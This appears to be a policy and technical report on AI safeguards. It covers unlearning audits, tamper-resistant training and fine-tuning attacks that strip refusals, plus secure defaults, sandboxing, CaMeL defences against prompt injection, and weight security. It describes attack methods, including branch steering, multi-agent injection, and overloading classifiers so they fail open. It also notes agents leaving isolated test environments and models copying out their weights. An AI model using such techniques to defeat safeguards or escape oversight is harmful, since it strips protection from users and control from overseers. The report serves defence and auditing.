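Much of the public evidence on unlearning still comes from small, old models. *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) tests its method for unlearning hazardous knowledge on Zephyr-7B, which Li and colleagues also used in 2024. It is hard to say how these methods would perform on a leading 2026 model.

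### The cost to legitimate work

| Study | What the researchers removed | Measured effect on other skills |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filter | Biology relevant to weapons | No decline outside biology |
| Chen and colleagues, document filter | Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | No significant decline at the chosen threshold |
| Rathi and Radford, token filter | Medicine | Slight decline in biology, none in other subjects |
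| Maiwald and colleagues, protein filter | Viral proteins | Almost no change for non-viral proteins |
| Li and colleagues, RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | MMLU down 1 to 2 points; basic virology and computer security lost |
| Lee and colleagues, unlearning and distillation | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | MMLU down 4.88% |

Averages like these hide losses in the subjects closest to the dangerous knowledge. MMLU covers 57 topics. If each counted equally, 40-point losses in virology and computer security would lower a model's average by only 1.4 points. Li and colleagues looked at the topics separately and found that RMU had removed introductory knowledge of both, a loss that a nursing student or a junior security analyst would notice.

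O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology because those topics overlap too much with WMDP. Their reason is sound, but it means they did not measure how much filtering reduced the models' usefulness to virologists. Among the protein models, filtering made the largest one noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, which is useful for designing vaccines as well as pathogens.

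Unlearning can also worsen a model's answers on subjects it was not meant to forget. The cyber defence survey describes models that learned to treat words from the forget set as a trigger, so they gave worse answers to harmless questions containing those words. Filtering seems less prone to this, but when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model with document filtering also refused many ordinary ones. The model with token removal learned to tell the two apart better than an unfiltered model did.

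### How to audit a claim of removal

An auditor should begin by asking the helpful-only model **varied questions**, both open-ended and multiple-choice, in wordings that the developer didn't use for unlearning. Deeb and Roger, for example, applied unlearning to plain statements and then tested with multiple-choice questions. A high score is enough to reject the claim that the knowledge was removed, but a low score could mean that the knowledge is only hidden.

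The next step is to retrain copies of the model on three kinds of text: harmless text on other subjects, a small set of related facts that don't give away the test answers, and a large set on the forbidden subject. If harmless text brings the skill back, the developer had only hidden it. Recovery from the related facts also suggests this. Recovery from the large set is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the subject for the first time.

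That is why the auditor needs **a model that never trained on the data**, put through the same retraining. The auditor can then plot each model's score against the amount of retraining. The following figures are invented, for an original model that scored 65%:

| Retraining steps | Unlearned model A | Unlearned model B | Model that never trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | 26% |
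| 100 | 58% | 29% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 38% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 55% | 56% |

Before retraining, models A and B appear equally to lack the dangerous knowledge. After 100 steps of retraining, it is clear that A had kept the knowledge, while B relearns it about as slowly as a model that starts without it. But after 10,000 steps, B also has a fair amount of the knowledge. B's results therefore support the claim that the developer removed the knowledge, but not the separate claim that an attacker can't restore it.

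Training a comparison model from scratch would be very expensive for a leading system. A developer could instead train two smaller models, one with the dangerous data and one without, though results may change with model size. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't need a comparison model trained on filtered data, which makes it the most practical option for an outside auditor. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so auditors can at least test their methods on a pair where they know which model was trained on filtered data.

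The auditor should try several training settings, as Lee and colleagues did, and report the one that recovers the most knowledge. Even then, a failed attempt doesn't show that other attempts would fail. The result should be given as a price that includes computing time, data and expert labour, since "10,000 steps" means little to an official and may cost $50. The auditor should also repeat the questions with relevant papers in the prompt, and with a search tool if users will have one.

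Slow recovery of dangerous knowledge during fine-tuning does not prove that the knowledge was removed. Some developers train models specifically to resist later fine-tuning, which can slow this recovery while the knowledge stays in the weights.

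## Training that resists later tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep a safeguard working after an attacker with access to the model's weights trains them further. It matters most for open-weight models, where any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Several methods did well in their inventors' tests, but none has held up reliably when other researchers attacked it. For an open-weight release, testing what the model can do without its safeguards is more informative.

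### A market for models without refusals

On 31 August 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 with open weights earlier that month. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that Abliteration advertises its version for offensive cyber work that other models refuse. The company says the model's reasoning and coding ability are unchanged. The modified model still blocks text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, but these limits were chosen by Abliteration rather than Z.ai.

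Many people give such models away. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive cyber work but left similar models up.

GLM-5.3 is capable enough that tampering with its safeguards matters. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a copy without safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

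### An inner loop and an outer loop

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known defence, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses the attack during training:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training.
2. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would.
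3. In the outer loop, it measures how much the attack achieved and adjusts the *original* weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. It also trains on harmless text to keep the model useful, then repeats the process with other simulated attacks.

Let *θ* be the model's weights and *A*(*θ*) the weights after a simulated attack. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

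*λ*₁ × average of *L*(tamper) at *A*(*θ*) + *λ*₂ × *L*(retain) at *θ*.

The first loss is low if the attacked model still fails at the dangerous task, and the second is low if the model works normally before any attack. *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the two losses. Ordinary safety training measures loss only at *θ*, so it does not optimize safeguards to survive later tampering.

The choice of *L*(tamper) was crucial. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for spreading its guesses about the next token evenly, which eventually worked along the whole simulated attack. When they tried making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered.

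Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the weights after an attack requires tracing that effect back through every step of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift *δ*, so that *A*(*θ*) = *θ* + *δ*. The outer loop then only has to find a change to *θ* that makes *θ* + *δ* safer.

Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who uses only fine-tuning and has limited computing power, such as enough for 500 steps. They tested their method, TAR, against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. An earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps.

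### Why TAR's measured durability shrank

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, using the original code, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Before an attack, the protected model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, no better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random elements of training. In its best run, each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before it had any safeguard.

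The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they had not been misreported. But an attacker can repeat a failed run and keep the best result, so a durability test should report the attacker's best result from many runs. A single run or an average can hide successful attacks.

Attacks also worked more consistently with standard training software and slightly different settings. The first public version of TAR scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format. A second version fixed this, but often gave nonsense answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 5% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the unprotected model.

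Qi and colleagues found that where TAR worked, it had made the attacker's training unstable in the first steps. It seems to have hindered some ways of training the model without making the knowledge much harder to recover.

They suggest that developers describe durability the way safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer knows what the test involved, and the rating is not a guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

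### Tests and defences since TAR

Later researchers have tested many more models and defences, with similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. They tried 40 training settings for each combination of model and attack. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

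TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the largest improvement among the defended models. But before any attack, the TAR model's general knowledge score was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Some defences did help against weaker tampering. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a business that fine-tunes a model for customer service and doesn't want to weaken its refusals by accident. In the benchmark, fine-tuning weakened refusals even when the data was harmless. A developer could reasonably claim resistance to accidental tampering, as long as it didn't present this as protection against an attacker.

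An attacker can also train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences and sorted them into two strategies. "Anchoring" defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" defences let the attack proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability. The researchers then applied six of the defences to four models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, at three training speeds.

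All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, and harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the defences made almost no difference by the end, with the defended models finishing within 0.013 of the undefended one. Harmfulness clearly stayed low only with a defence called VAA on the model Zephyr, where it never exceeded 0.07. However, that model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on general tests against 0.66 without the defence, and VAA might not have kept working beyond three passes through the data.

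The developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. A newer method, PATCHER, tries to narrow this gap by simulating longer attacks, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). TAR simulates a new attack for every outer step, which is expensive. If a developer took 1,000 outer steps and simulated a 500-step attack each time, it would need 500,000 attack steps. PATCHER computes the shift *δ* from one long attack and reuses it. If it reused each shift 50 times, the same training would need 10,000 attack steps. It minimises

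*α* × *L*(safe) at *θ* + *δ*, plus (1 − *α*) × *L*(safe) at *θ*,

where *L*(safe) measures how badly the model predicts safe answers and *α* sets how much the attacked model counts.

PATCHER does better than TAR, but not well enough to protect a dangerous model. After attacks on a small Qwen model trained with PATCHER, between 16% and 71% of harmful requests succeeded, depending on the attack data and the test questions. This compares with 25% to 76% for ordinary safety training and 72% to 97% for TAR, which its inventors had designed mainly to restrict knowledge. In its worst case, PATCHER lowered the success rate only from 76% to 71%. The attacker also keeps an advantage because, under the assumptions of the mathematical analysis, the bound on the defender's error grows with the gap between the simulated attack and the real one, and the attacker can always widen that gap.

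Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, still looks more durable.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can also assume that every safeguard will fail and measure the capabilities an attacker would then have. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch.

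The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. The second step matters because a model that no longer refuses may still be less capable than one a determined attacker could produce.

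OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of its o3 model without refusals, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one test and worse on the others. In SecureBio's tests, the two performed about equally. Existing open-weight models scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss on most biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High capability.

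This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate because it doesn't depend on any safeguard lasting. But OpenAI can't recall the weights, so the result has to stay true as fine-tuning methods improve, and a test from August 2025 can't establish that. The comparison with existing open-weight models also uses a baseline that rises as developers release better models, so the fixed High threshold is the better limit.

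Few other developers seem to have published anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

For Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice, the test also implies that a developer can publish a model's weights if the fully modified model stays below the danger threshold, even though its refusals are easy to remove. Otherwise, current tamper-resistant training is too weak to justify publishing them.

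### Auditing durability as a curve

An official needs to know how dangerous a model becomes as an attacker spends more. A claim that the model "resists 500 steps of fine-tuning" describes only one point on that curve. Let *H*(*c*) be the highest harmful capability that any attack costing at most *c* achieves, counting only attacks that leave the model with, say, at least 90% of its general capability. *H* never falls as *c* grows, because an attacker with more money can always use a cheaper attack.

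The table gives an invented example. Each training run costs $50, roughly the estimated cost of 10,000 steps on a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the attacker keeps the best result. Each percentage is the share of dangerous test tasks that the model completes.

| Attacker's total spending | Training runs | Defended model | Undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| $50 | 1 | 8% | 70% |
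| $500 | 10 | 20% | 78% |
| $5,000 | 100 | 62% | 80% |
| $50,000 | 1,000 | 79% | 80% |

An auditor who stopped after one run would think the defence was excellent. On the full curve, if the highest tolerable rate is 25%, the defence raises the attacker's cost from at most $50 to between $500 and $5,000. That is a real improvement, but it wouldn't stop the novice attacker described in some safety cases, who has just under $30,000.

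As in a test of unlearning, the auditor should report how much computing time and expert work the attack took, not just the number of training steps. The results should also list every training setting tried, including those that failed. The auditor should report the attacker's data separately. Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the attacker trained, but not how many different examples the attacker had. An auditor could draw one curve for data that anyone can download and another for data that only specialists could assemble.

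The curve should start with attacks that involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that such attacks raised success rates on defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. To find where the curve can stop, the auditor can double the attacker's budget. If harmful capability still rises, the test was too short.

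The limit on how much general capability an attacked model can lose before the auditor disregards it also has to be fixed in advance. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general capability fell from 0.57 to 0.50, a loss of about 13%. The defence would pass if the limit were 10%, because the auditor would disregard this model, but fail if the limit were 15%.

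Some researchers prefer a single score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply safety by general capability at each point in a fine-tuning attack and measure the area under the resulting curve:

score = ∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*.

Multiplying safety by capability gives a low score to a safeguard that works by ruining the model. TAR had high safety but came last of eleven models because its general capability had collapsed. However, the top model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, had no special tamper defence. An official also can't tell from a combined score when a model becomes dangerous, so the score is useful for comparing research methods but a poor basis for a legal limit.

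### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed nearly as well as leading US models. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 22 other organisations signed Nvidia's open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

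The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets many researchers find weaknesses and build safeguards. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

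Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". A ban on their use by US businesses would do little about misuse, he argued, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He proposed three other measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
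- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation of competitors' models.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from.

He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years.

Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, describes the position as opposing a ban while banning the conditions that make good open-weight models possible. Its main objection is to the crackdown on distillation. It argues that testing would catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, so the crackdown hurts cheaper competitors without improving safety. It also warns that mandatory tests can become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

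The objection about distillation is right as far as misuse goes. But Amodei defends that measure mainly as a way to keep authoritarian governments from catching up with the United States, and people who don't share that aim have little reason to support it. The worry about cost is also reasonable, since few small developers could afford a test like OpenAI's. In the statement, Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, which would help startups until their models became capable enough to lose the exemption.

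Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's business model helps predict its position. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and had agreed to buy Hugging Face by November. The White House has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which The Next Web calls a direct commercial injury to Anthropic. Techdirt doubts the accusation because Fable 5 had been available for such a short time.

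The research on tamper resistance gives each side some support. Qi and colleagues could find TAR's weaknesses because its inventors had published the protected models, which is how the signatories expect openness to work. But publishing a repaired version of an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded, so an attacker who keeps an old copy can still exploit the weakness.

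Whether mandatory testing would amount to a ban depends on the pass mark, which Amodei does not specify. If a model's refusals had to survive fine-tuning by a well-funded attacker, probably no capable open-weight model could pass today. If the model only had to stay below a danger threshold after worst-case fine-tuning, gpt-oss would have passed in 2025. The rule would then block only models that are dangerous without safeguards. A closed model with the same abilities as a blocked model might still pass because of its classifiers and account controls. In that case, the rule would be stricter for open weights in practice, for the reason the letter's signatories concede.

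The US government had adopted neither a ban nor mandatory tests by early September. The voluntary pre-release checks it introduced in August exempt all open-source models, according to Wright.

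## Secure defaults, access limits and system design

The developer of a hosted model decides which safeguards are on by default, who can use the model, and what the model can access. These limits can work even if the model would otherwise do harm. Officials often ask for them using a term from software security, "secure by default", which has a fairly clear meaning for products and their settings but needs some adaptation for AI models.

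### From software settings to AI models

In April 2023, the US cyber agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published guidance for software makers, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. It defines a product as secure by default if it is "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box", at no extra charge. The most important security controls start switched on, and the product warns customers that changing a safe setting increases their risk. The agencies compare these controls to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

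CISA and a larger group of partners updated the guidance in October 2023. In the introduction, *Overview*, they extend it to makers of AI systems and models, and add that some practices "may need modification" for AI, without specifying which. The guidance is voluntary, though Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) describes it as a step towards holding software makers liable for security flaws.

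From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) will require products with digital elements, where applicable, to reach the market "with a secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

It is unclear how far the Act applies to AI models. *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), a handout from a workshop on the Act, defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A file of weights consists of numbers, so it may not qualify by itself. A chatbot app is clearly software. The handout's definition of a product also includes remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs for one of its functions, so the Act could plausibly cover the servers behind the app.

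Two other documents deal with AI directly. The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in December. Both contain a rule that an AI system's permissions on other systems are "only provided as required for functionality". This rule is more useful than the words "secure by default", which neither document relies on.

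All these texts mainly protect customers from outside attackers, so they can assume the customer wants the safeguards to work. When someone misuses an AI model, the attacker may be the customer. A safeguard that is on by default but that anyone can switch off would be secure by default in the ordinary sense, yet it wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The Cyber Resilience Act even lets users opt out of a product's activity logging. That is reasonable for a home device, but it would let someone using an AI model to plan an attack keep their activity from being recorded.

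An official who applies the phrase to models therefore has to add a rule about who may change the defaults. The official also needs separate evidence of how much a classifier catches, because a setting shows only that the classifier is running.

### Five requirements an auditor can check

The table turns the phrase into requirements for a hosted model. Their wording is illustrative and in places goes beyond the source texts.

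| Item | Requirement | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | Every account starts with all safeguards on, and only a vetted customer can have one turned off | The Cyber Resilience Act's secure default configuration, which doesn't require vetting |
| Tool permissions | An agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and loses them when the task ends | The permissions rule of ETSI and the UK code, which sets no expiry |
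| Fine-tuning | The developer screens customers' training examples and tests each altered model before anyone uses it | Separate, restricted environments for tuning, in both AI documents |
| Logging | The developer records every tool call and every change to a safeguard, with no opt-out | Logs of system and user actions, in both AI documents |
| Monitor failure | If a classifier or monitor stops responding, the system withholds the answer or action | A general duty to withstand "AI system failure", in both AI documents |

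TamperBench found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Testing the fine-tuned model matters because a developer that only screens the examples would miss this.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the system "fails open", 10,000 requests a day go through unscreened, and an attacker who can overload the classifier can choose when this happens. If it "fails closed", those 10,000 requests go unanswered, though nearly all of them are legitimate. Failing closed is clearly better for a model that could give serious help with weapons.

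The choice is harder for agents, since one that halts halfway through moving a company's database could do damage. A sensible rule would let the agent finish or undo the current step but not start anything irreversible.

### Staged access and identity checks

Staged access limits who can use a capability. A developer might offer the public a model with every safeguard on, let verified professionals use it with fewer refusals, and reserve its most dangerous abilities for a few named partners. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer can also widen access gradually, as Samwald and colleagues suggest, and monitor how earlier users behave.

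Access tiers can be very effective because they reduce the number of attackers who get to try. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a capability. If all of them can reach it through the public model and 5% get past the classifier, five succeed. If the developer offers the capability only to vetted users and wrongly admits two of the 100, at most two succeed, even if the vetted version has no classifier.

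An identity check establishes who someone is, which is only weak evidence of what they intend. It also fails if a vetted user sells or loses control of an account. Strict vetting shuts out people with good reasons for access but no well-known employer, such as independent security researchers. A developer making a claim about an access tier should therefore report the share of unsuitable applicants it admits, the share of suitable ones it rejects, and how long it takes to revoke access. An auditor can estimate both error rates by submitting test applications.

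### Isolation and limited permissions

Developers isolate an agent by running it in a sandbox, such as a virtual machine, where software outside the model controls which files and networks the agent can reach. If the sandbox has no connection to the internet, the agent can't send a file there, whatever it has been told or decides to do. In July 2026, agents left test environments that were supposed to isolate them, so developers have to test a claim of isolation like any other.

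Most useful agents need some connections, so software outside the model also has to check each action. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such a system, assuming that the attacker already controls the model. The researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly instead of trying to trick the model into making them. This is a good design because the model's own refusals can't hide weak enforcement. The system reduced performance by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

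The results also show why a test needs an undefended baseline. One type of attack, removing a user, succeeded in 0% of cases both with and without the defence, so its failure is no evidence that the defence works.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text from triggering actions

Agents read emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. An attacker can hide instructions in such text, and a model may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called indirect prompt injection. Developers can train models to ignore these instructions, but training gives no guarantee. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which changes the system around the model instead.

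Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. Drawing on the accounts in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the process has four steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary.
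2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it.

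The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only actions that the privileged model wrote into the program before the system processed any untrusted text. An attacker's text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch, even if the attacker controls everything the quarantined model outputs.

The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, trustworthy tool descriptions and a trustworthy user. CaMeL protects a user from other people's instructions, so it does nothing about a user who asks for help with a weapon.

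A quarantined model that has been fooled can still return false information, such as a misleading summary. The policies in step 4 limit the damage. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on one model. With policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, the system blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. An auditor should therefore ask which policies are active, since "we use CaMeL" could describe either setup.

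### What CaMeL costs

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Cost of CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, 112 industrial tasks, five models | Not measured on these tasks | 21.6 points fewer tasks completed on average; 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| *SecureClaw*, general office and travel tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed, against 59 for a rival design |
| *AgentSys*, the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini | Not listed separately | 6.09 million tokens, against 2.60 and 2.37 million for two other designs |
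| Foerster and colleagues, tasks on a computer screen | Not comparable | At best 57% of leading models' usual performance |

The middle rows come from *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026), which both present designs that compete with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL. By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an ordinary agent. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in which model does the planning. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss in task performance tended to shrink as models became more capable. They also had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program without seeing any results.

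Most of the observed failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can try something else, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches it planned for. This is especially limiting for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), these agents needed plans with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for agents that use simpler tools.

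Foerster and colleagues also found a weakness they call branch steering, in which a misleading image or button can send the agent down a harmful branch already in the plan. Policies are hard to apply here because the same click could close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

The guarantee also fails when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent in a team with CaMeL, then showed that one agent could pass untrusted text to another, which treated the text as an instruction from its user. Across five models with 949 attack trials each, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with each agent protected separately. None succeeded once the researchers made agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On the industrial tasks, this change lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average.

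One of the five models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. This is good evidence about those attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of general robustness, because other tests have found successful attacks against every leading model they covered. The repaired system's result of zero successful attacks is stronger evidence because an argument about the system's design supports it. But that argument assumes the interpreter is correct, and the current one can miss some ways in which untrusted data influences a value.

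### Knowledge in a removable part of the network

A developer can also try to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during pretraining and then delete that part. One version of this idea is called gradient routing. The developer reserves some of the weights before training starts. Normally, each piece of training text changes every weight slightly. With routing, the change is

change in weight = −*η* × *m* × *g*,

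where *g* is the adjustment that ordinary training would call for, *η* sets the size of each step, and *m* is a switch. When the text is about, say, enhancing pathogens, *m* is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all the others, so only the reserved part learns from it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The main advantage is that one training run produces both a complete model for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. With data filtering, a developer would have to train the two separately.

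The method guarantees only that *flagged* text never directly changed the general weights. It shares the weaknesses of data filtering, including missed text and later retraining, so an auditor should use the same retraining tests.

### Which limits come with a guarantee

| Limit | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | People outside the tier can't use the capability | Accounts and weights are secure | Misuse by people inside the tier |
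| Isolation | The agent can't reach anything outside the sandbox | The sandbox has no exploitable flaw and nobody has misconfigured it | Harm through permitted connections |
| Limited permissions | The agent can't perform an action it has no permission for | Every action goes through the check | Harmful use of permitted actions |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan | A trusted user, a correct interpreter and a single agent or the repaired version | False data, branch steering and misuse by the user |
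| Removable knowledge | Flagged text didn't directly change the remaining weights | The training software applied the switch correctly | Knowledge from unflagged text, and later retraining |

These guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, but classifiers and refusal training offer no comparable guarantees. An auditor can check most of the assumptions by inspecting software and settings, which is easier than predicting what a model will do.

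### Protecting the weights

Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access or release. This protection supports every other safeguard on a hosted model, because someone who steals the weights escapes the access tiers, classifiers, permissions and logs. In a "Security Goal", each company specifies which attackers it must stop, including insiders.

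Appendix 4 is much more concrete than the Code's language on safeguards. Among other things, signatories must:

- Keep a register of every device and location that stores weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device.
- Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security as appropriate, and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip.
- Check at least every six months which people and programs are authorised to access the weights.
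- Run background checks on employees and contractors who could reasonably obtain access.
- Run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that they copy out their own weights.

The sandbox rule appears under insider threats, so Samwald and colleagues treat the model itself as a possible insider. A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

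Signatories must also harden the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights, for example by limiting the output rate. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte. A thief who could send out 10 megabytes a second would need about 28 hours to copy it. At 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take over three years, which gives the company far more time to notice.

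The commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense when a thief could download something better, but the commitment doesn't address a model that is weaker overall and stronger in biology. Samwald and colleagues also call for outside security reviews where "internal expertise is inadequate", which leaves the company to judge its own expertise. ETSI and the UK government recommend independent security testers but don't require them.

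### The auditor's checks

A **configuration review** starts with a new, ordinary account on each platform that offers the model. The auditor records which safeguards are on, then tries to turn each one off. The developer should supply a list of every customer with an exemption, and the auditor can pick some at random and ask to see the evidence used to vet them. To test whether the system fails open, meaning that it still answers when the classifier is down, the auditor should also disconnect the classifier in a copy of the live system and send a request that the classifier would normally block.

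In a **permission inventory**, the auditor lists everything an agent is allowed to read, change, send or spend, and compares the list with the agent's logs. If an agent has 40 permissions and used only 12 of them in three months, the developer should explain the other 28. Some may be legitimate, such as permission to restore a backup. The auditor should also check combinations of permissions. An agent that can read private files, read strangers' emails and send messages could leak data, even if each permission looks reasonable on its own.

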